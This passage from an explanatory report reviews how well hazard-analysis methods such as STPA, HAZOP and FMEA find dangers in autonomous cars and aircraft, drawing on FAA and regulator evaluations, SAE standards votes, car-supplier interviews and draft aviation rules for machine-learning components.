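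Accident records also leave out the hazards that were found and corrected. Suppose a team finds and corrects 95 of 100 dangerous scenarios in a car. All the resulting accidents will come from the other five, so an investigator who studied only accidents would conclude that the team had missed every hazard. A second team that corrected 50 scenarios would appear equally bad. To compare the teams, the investigator would need to know how many accidents each had prevented, or at least how many accidents similar cars had over the same distance.

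### How to make the check fair

Companies could deposit a dated copy of each hazard analysis with a regulator or another independent body before putting a vehicle on the road. After a serious accident, that body would release the copy so reviewers could see whether it included the accident scenario, where the scenario ranked, and what the company did about it. Reviewers would also need the rest of the list, because a team that ranked the scenario third out of 50 did much better than one that included it among 1,000 unranked possibilities. Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes obtained the manufacturer's earlier safety assessments, so such a check is possible.

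Reviewers should also study events chosen by a fixed rule, such as every recall and every emergency stop above a certain severity. Otherwise, they would study only the most shocking accidents, which are likely to be the least typical. Near misses are useful because they include some cases where a safeguard worked.

Researchers could test the methods without waiting for companies to cooperate. They could collect pre-accident design descriptions for ten systems, five of which later had accidents, and give them to teams who did not know the outcomes. Each team would use one method to rank the most dangerous scenarios for every system. The researchers would then check how high the real accidents ranked, using matching criteria set in advance. The Tempe and San Francisco accidents are too well known for this, but less famous recalls could work. The researchers would also check whether teams using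 each method raised just as many alarms about the five systems that had no accidents.

The main obstacle to depositing analyses is legal. If a company records a hazard, decides to accept it and the hazard later injures someone, the document could become evidence against the company. Managers might therefore keep the official analysis short. US law already bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in civil suits for damages, and lawmakers could extend similar protection to deposited analyses. Companies would then have less reason to leave hazards out, but people injured by a recorded hazard might lose their best evidence that the company knew about it.

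## What practitioners, aviation authorities and standards bodies have concluded

Most practitioners and officials who have given an opinion think engineers should keep the older methods for autonomous systems and add to them, and many favour adding STPA. They have long experience, but much of it is with conventional software. A co-author of the STPA handbook led the most detailed study.

### Regulators learn STPA

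*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), published through the US Department of Transportation, reports the results of a project sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. About 20 experts from the FAA, its European counterpart EASA, Brazil's ANAC, the UN aviation agency ICAO, and NASA learned STPA and judged it against current practice. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the existing methods well. They gave their own views, not their agencies' official positions. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt, who works for the FAA, was one of the project's two sponsors.

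Some participants drew up questions about STPA before the group studied it. The group then took a short class, attended workshops, and applied STPA to real aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. A separate team collected records of operational events involving those systems. The analysts saw these records only after finishing their analysis.

One aircraft system shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust when the pilots abandon a takeoff. Shutting down an engine in flight is an obvious unsafe control action. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes how analysts asked what could make the software register that the aircraft was on the ground with a stuck engine. The paper lists three flaws that could shut down both engines. One required two failures and another required one. The third required none, because three systems could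 interact to shut down both engines if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

The same flaws had caused two real events, in 2016 and 2018, but neither led to an accident. In the second, an aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew could not restart its engines, and maintenance staff found no failed component.

This is better evidence than an opinion survey because the analysts identified flaws behind events they did not know about. But the system may not be typical. Engineers at Rolls-Royce had used STPA to find flaws in a similar one in 2014, so the organisers had reason to expect good results. No new team applied fault trees to the system for comparison, and Thomas and Van Houdt don't report how many of the participants' other findings were wrong.

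In an appendix, they summarise a fairer test that Thomas presented in 2020. Separate teams of professional analysts applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system whose design flaws had led to catastrophic events unknown to the teams. Only STPA users found the critical flaws. The appendix also covers 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, but reports no hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. Sulaman and colleagues found eight such hazards in one car system, so the selection is probably one-sided.

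### The 737 MAX question

At the end of the project, the participants answered the questions drawn up at the start. The published percentages fit 16 respondents, which gives these counts:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will STPA produce important safety insights beyond those of current processes? | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Would it catch the 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice? | 11 | 1 | 4 |
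| Does it add a capability for future technologies such as increasing autonomy? | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Should it become part of safety assessment? | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Will it? | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The 11 people who thought STPA would have been more reliable already knew this, so they had the benefit of hindsight. The discussion of the crashes ran longer than planned and some participants missed part of it, but the organisers still asked them the question. Thomas and Van Houdt say that some regulators and industry groups had used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before receiving the investigators' findings. That would be much stronger evidence, but they don't describe those analyses in enough detail for readers to judge them.

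The project barely examined learned components. Thomas and Van Houdt list AI among the sources of accidents that STPA can cover, and some participants had backgrounds in machine learning in aviation. But the engine-shutdown system follows rules that engineers wrote, so analysts could work out why it would give a dangerous command. The 14 favourable answers about future technologies are predictions, and the question mentioned autonomy and electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, not trained networks.

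### Why companies might not use it

The participants acknowledged obstacles inside their own agencies. The FAA has no guidance for companies that want to submit an STPA-based safety assessment and no specific criteria for staff who would review one, and its staff have too little practice with the method. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend that every STPA team include an expert facilitator, a role that typically requires years of experience on large projects.

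Companies also have little reason to tell regulators about hazards that a new method finds but the required methods miss, because reporting them could delay certification and bring extra scrutiny. The participants suggested pilot programmes in which companies would openly use STPA and discuss the results with regulators. About 70 other FAA staff who had taken earlier classes that included STPA were also favourable overall, though one was unsure how an oversight organisation would use the method directly.

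Aviation engineers on an SAE International standards committee were more divided. The committee, which writes the main safety assessment guidelines for civil aircraft, voted on AIR6913, a draft document on using STPA alongside those guidelines. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reported 48 votes in favour and 32 against. The draft needed 60 votes (75%) to pass. All the opponents proposed wording they would accept, so they were not necessarily rejecting STPA itself. The vote did not measure how many hazards engineers can find with the draft.

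STPA has had more success with standards that are not specific to aircraft. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), J3187, began in 2022 as automotive guidance and now covers any industry. In September 2023 SAE added an appendix on using STPA for SOTIF evaluations. SAE published a formal standard, J3307, in March 2025 as *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) explains that J3307 sets out what an STPA must include, while J3187 describes how to do one. According to Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of J3307* (2025), J3307 took five years to produce.

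With J3307, a customer can require STPA in a contract and check that a supplier has completed every step. That makes the method easier to adopt, but a supplier could complete every step and still overlook an important hazard.

### Carmakers and their suppliers

An STPA analyst normally diagrams the whole system, which is difficult in the car industry because no single company knows all the details. A carmaker may buy an object detector from a supplier that won't reveal how it works, while the supplier may know little about the rest of the car. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, interviewed 14 safety experts about this between January and March 2023. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience in safety. Most confirmed that suppliers lack information an analyst would need:

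| Problem | Experts who confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not share all technical information | 12 |
| Suppliers do not receive a definition of the complete vehicle function | 12 |
| Suppliers see only the requirements and information relevant to their own part | 11 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios | 8 |

Nouri and colleagues identified five challenges, three supported by the interviews and two by published work. One of the challenges from published work is that engineers can't trace a carmaker's STPA results through to its supplier's. The manufacturer with the retrained pedestrian detector would face this problem if another company had trained the network.

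Under their remedy, Sub-STPA, the carmaker analyses the vehicle and passes safety requirements down to the supplier, which then applies STPA only to its own part. For a vision system, this reduces the supplier's diagram from eight elements to two. In the emergency braking example, the supplier would receive the 17-metre detection requirement and look for ways its camera and network could fail to meet it.

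After watching recorded explanations of both approaches, 11 of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier. The researchers didn't reveal which approach was theirs, so the experts felt less pressure to be polite. But the experts had not tried either approach for the study, and they judged convenience more than how well each approach finds hazards. All 14 worked in Sweden's car industry, and two of the three researchers worked for Volvo Cars, which would benefit from an easier way to divide the work.

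Sub-STPA also makes the supplier depend on the carmaker's analysis. If the carmaker sets no limit on false reports, the supplier has no requirement that would lead it to consider unnecessary braking. The 2022 edition of J3187, which provides guidance on STPA, instead recommends older methods, either fault trees or FMEA, for the more detailed levels of a design.

### A workshop and a guide from York

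Thirty people from 20 universities, regulators and companies discussed risk methods at an invitation-only workshop in Dublin in August 2022. They worked in three groups, which all discussed the same questions. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) merged the groups' views into one account in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, so readers can't tell how many people agreed with each point.

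The workshop participants considered the existing methods a good starting point that would benefit from new guide words. They wanted analysts to recognise the methods' limits before relying on the results, especially for hazards that arise from interactions or unexpected AI behaviour. They recommended using new methods alongside the old ones, but noted that nobody has clear criteria for deciding when an existing method is adequate. Participants in the two earlier workshops, in 2019 and 2021, had been more critical, calling many existing methods inadequate.

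The group was less sure that analysis based on scenarios is still suitable, because an AI system can fail after a small change in its situation and working through every variation may be almost impossible. That doubt would apply to SACE and SOTIF as well as to older methods. The participants also thought that many methods for predicting human error suit simple, repetitive tasks better than the supervision that autonomous systems require.

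Even experienced specialists can recommend a manoeuvre without thinking of the case in which it is dangerous. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. Thieme and colleagues suggested that driving to a parking space before stopping might have been less disruptive. Seven months after they published this, the Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a street in the same city while pulling over. The suggestion was reasonable for the blocked street, and they had also urged developers to consider what failing safely means in each situation.

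In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, part of York's automotive guidance, Hawkins describes HAZOP and STPA as the two most commonly adopted techniques for autonomous driving, but gives no survey figures. He reports that the techniques suggested in ISO 26262, including brainstorming, checklists and FMEA, have not proved particularly effective because there are so many driving situations to consider.

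Hawkins also identifies weaknesses in the two popular methods. HAZOP teams have little guidance on choosing guide words for autonomous driving, and STPA analysts have no systematic procedure for the last step, identifying causes. He cites US government work that applied both methods to an automated lane-centring system. The HAZOP analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions from the 168 combinations. The STPA analysts listed more than 1,000 causal factors. These figures give an idea of how much an engineering team would have to review, but they can't be used to compare the methods because one counts malfunctions and the other counts causes.

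### What the car standards ask for

The main automotive documents differ in how far they specify a method:

| Document | Subject | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Requires HARA and suggests several techniques for finding the hazards |
| ISO 21448 | SOTIF | Recommends STPA |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Recommends STPA |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Leaves the method open |

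Nouri and colleagues report two recommendations to use STPA. Neither rules out other methods, so a carmaker could still use HAZOP.

Two newer documents deal more directly with automation and machine learning. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components, including their safety requirements, training data and performance after release. Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so they still need a hazard analysis of the vehicle to know what the AI component must do.

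### Aviation limits what a learned component may do

Civil aviation has taken a more cautious approach. Aircraft developers begin with a functional hazard assessment, listing how each function could fail and how severe the effects would be. The severity determines a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. The current edition of SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers this process for new designs and refers engineers to separate documents for aircraft already in service.

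A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has been drafting a standard for machine learning. The seventh draft, presented in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), keeps the functional hazard assessment and adds requirements for data, training and testing. It allows only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and the network may not keep learning in use. Engineers can't use the standard if the learned component is assessed above level C, which excludes any function whose failure could be catastrophic. Under the same rule, carmakers could not use the standard for a driverless taxi's pedestrian detector unless something else reliably prevented deaths when the detector missed a pedestrian.

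The committee has therefore left the hazard analysis largely unchanged and restricted the use of learned components instead. This is sensible while nobody can fully explain or verify a trained network, but it depends on a correct severity rating. If the engineers overlook a dangerous effect, they may put the learned component at level C when it belongs at A. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a case at the helicopter maker Bell, where engineers used STPA alongside the standard process. They found that some complex unsafe behaviours could not be recorded in a functional hazard assessment even after STPA had revealed them.

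The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the first issue in June 2026, after a second ballot. The first issue excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not cover agents like those that flew the XQ-58A, even in civil use. A later issue is meant to include it, and EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target date for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA is also moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.
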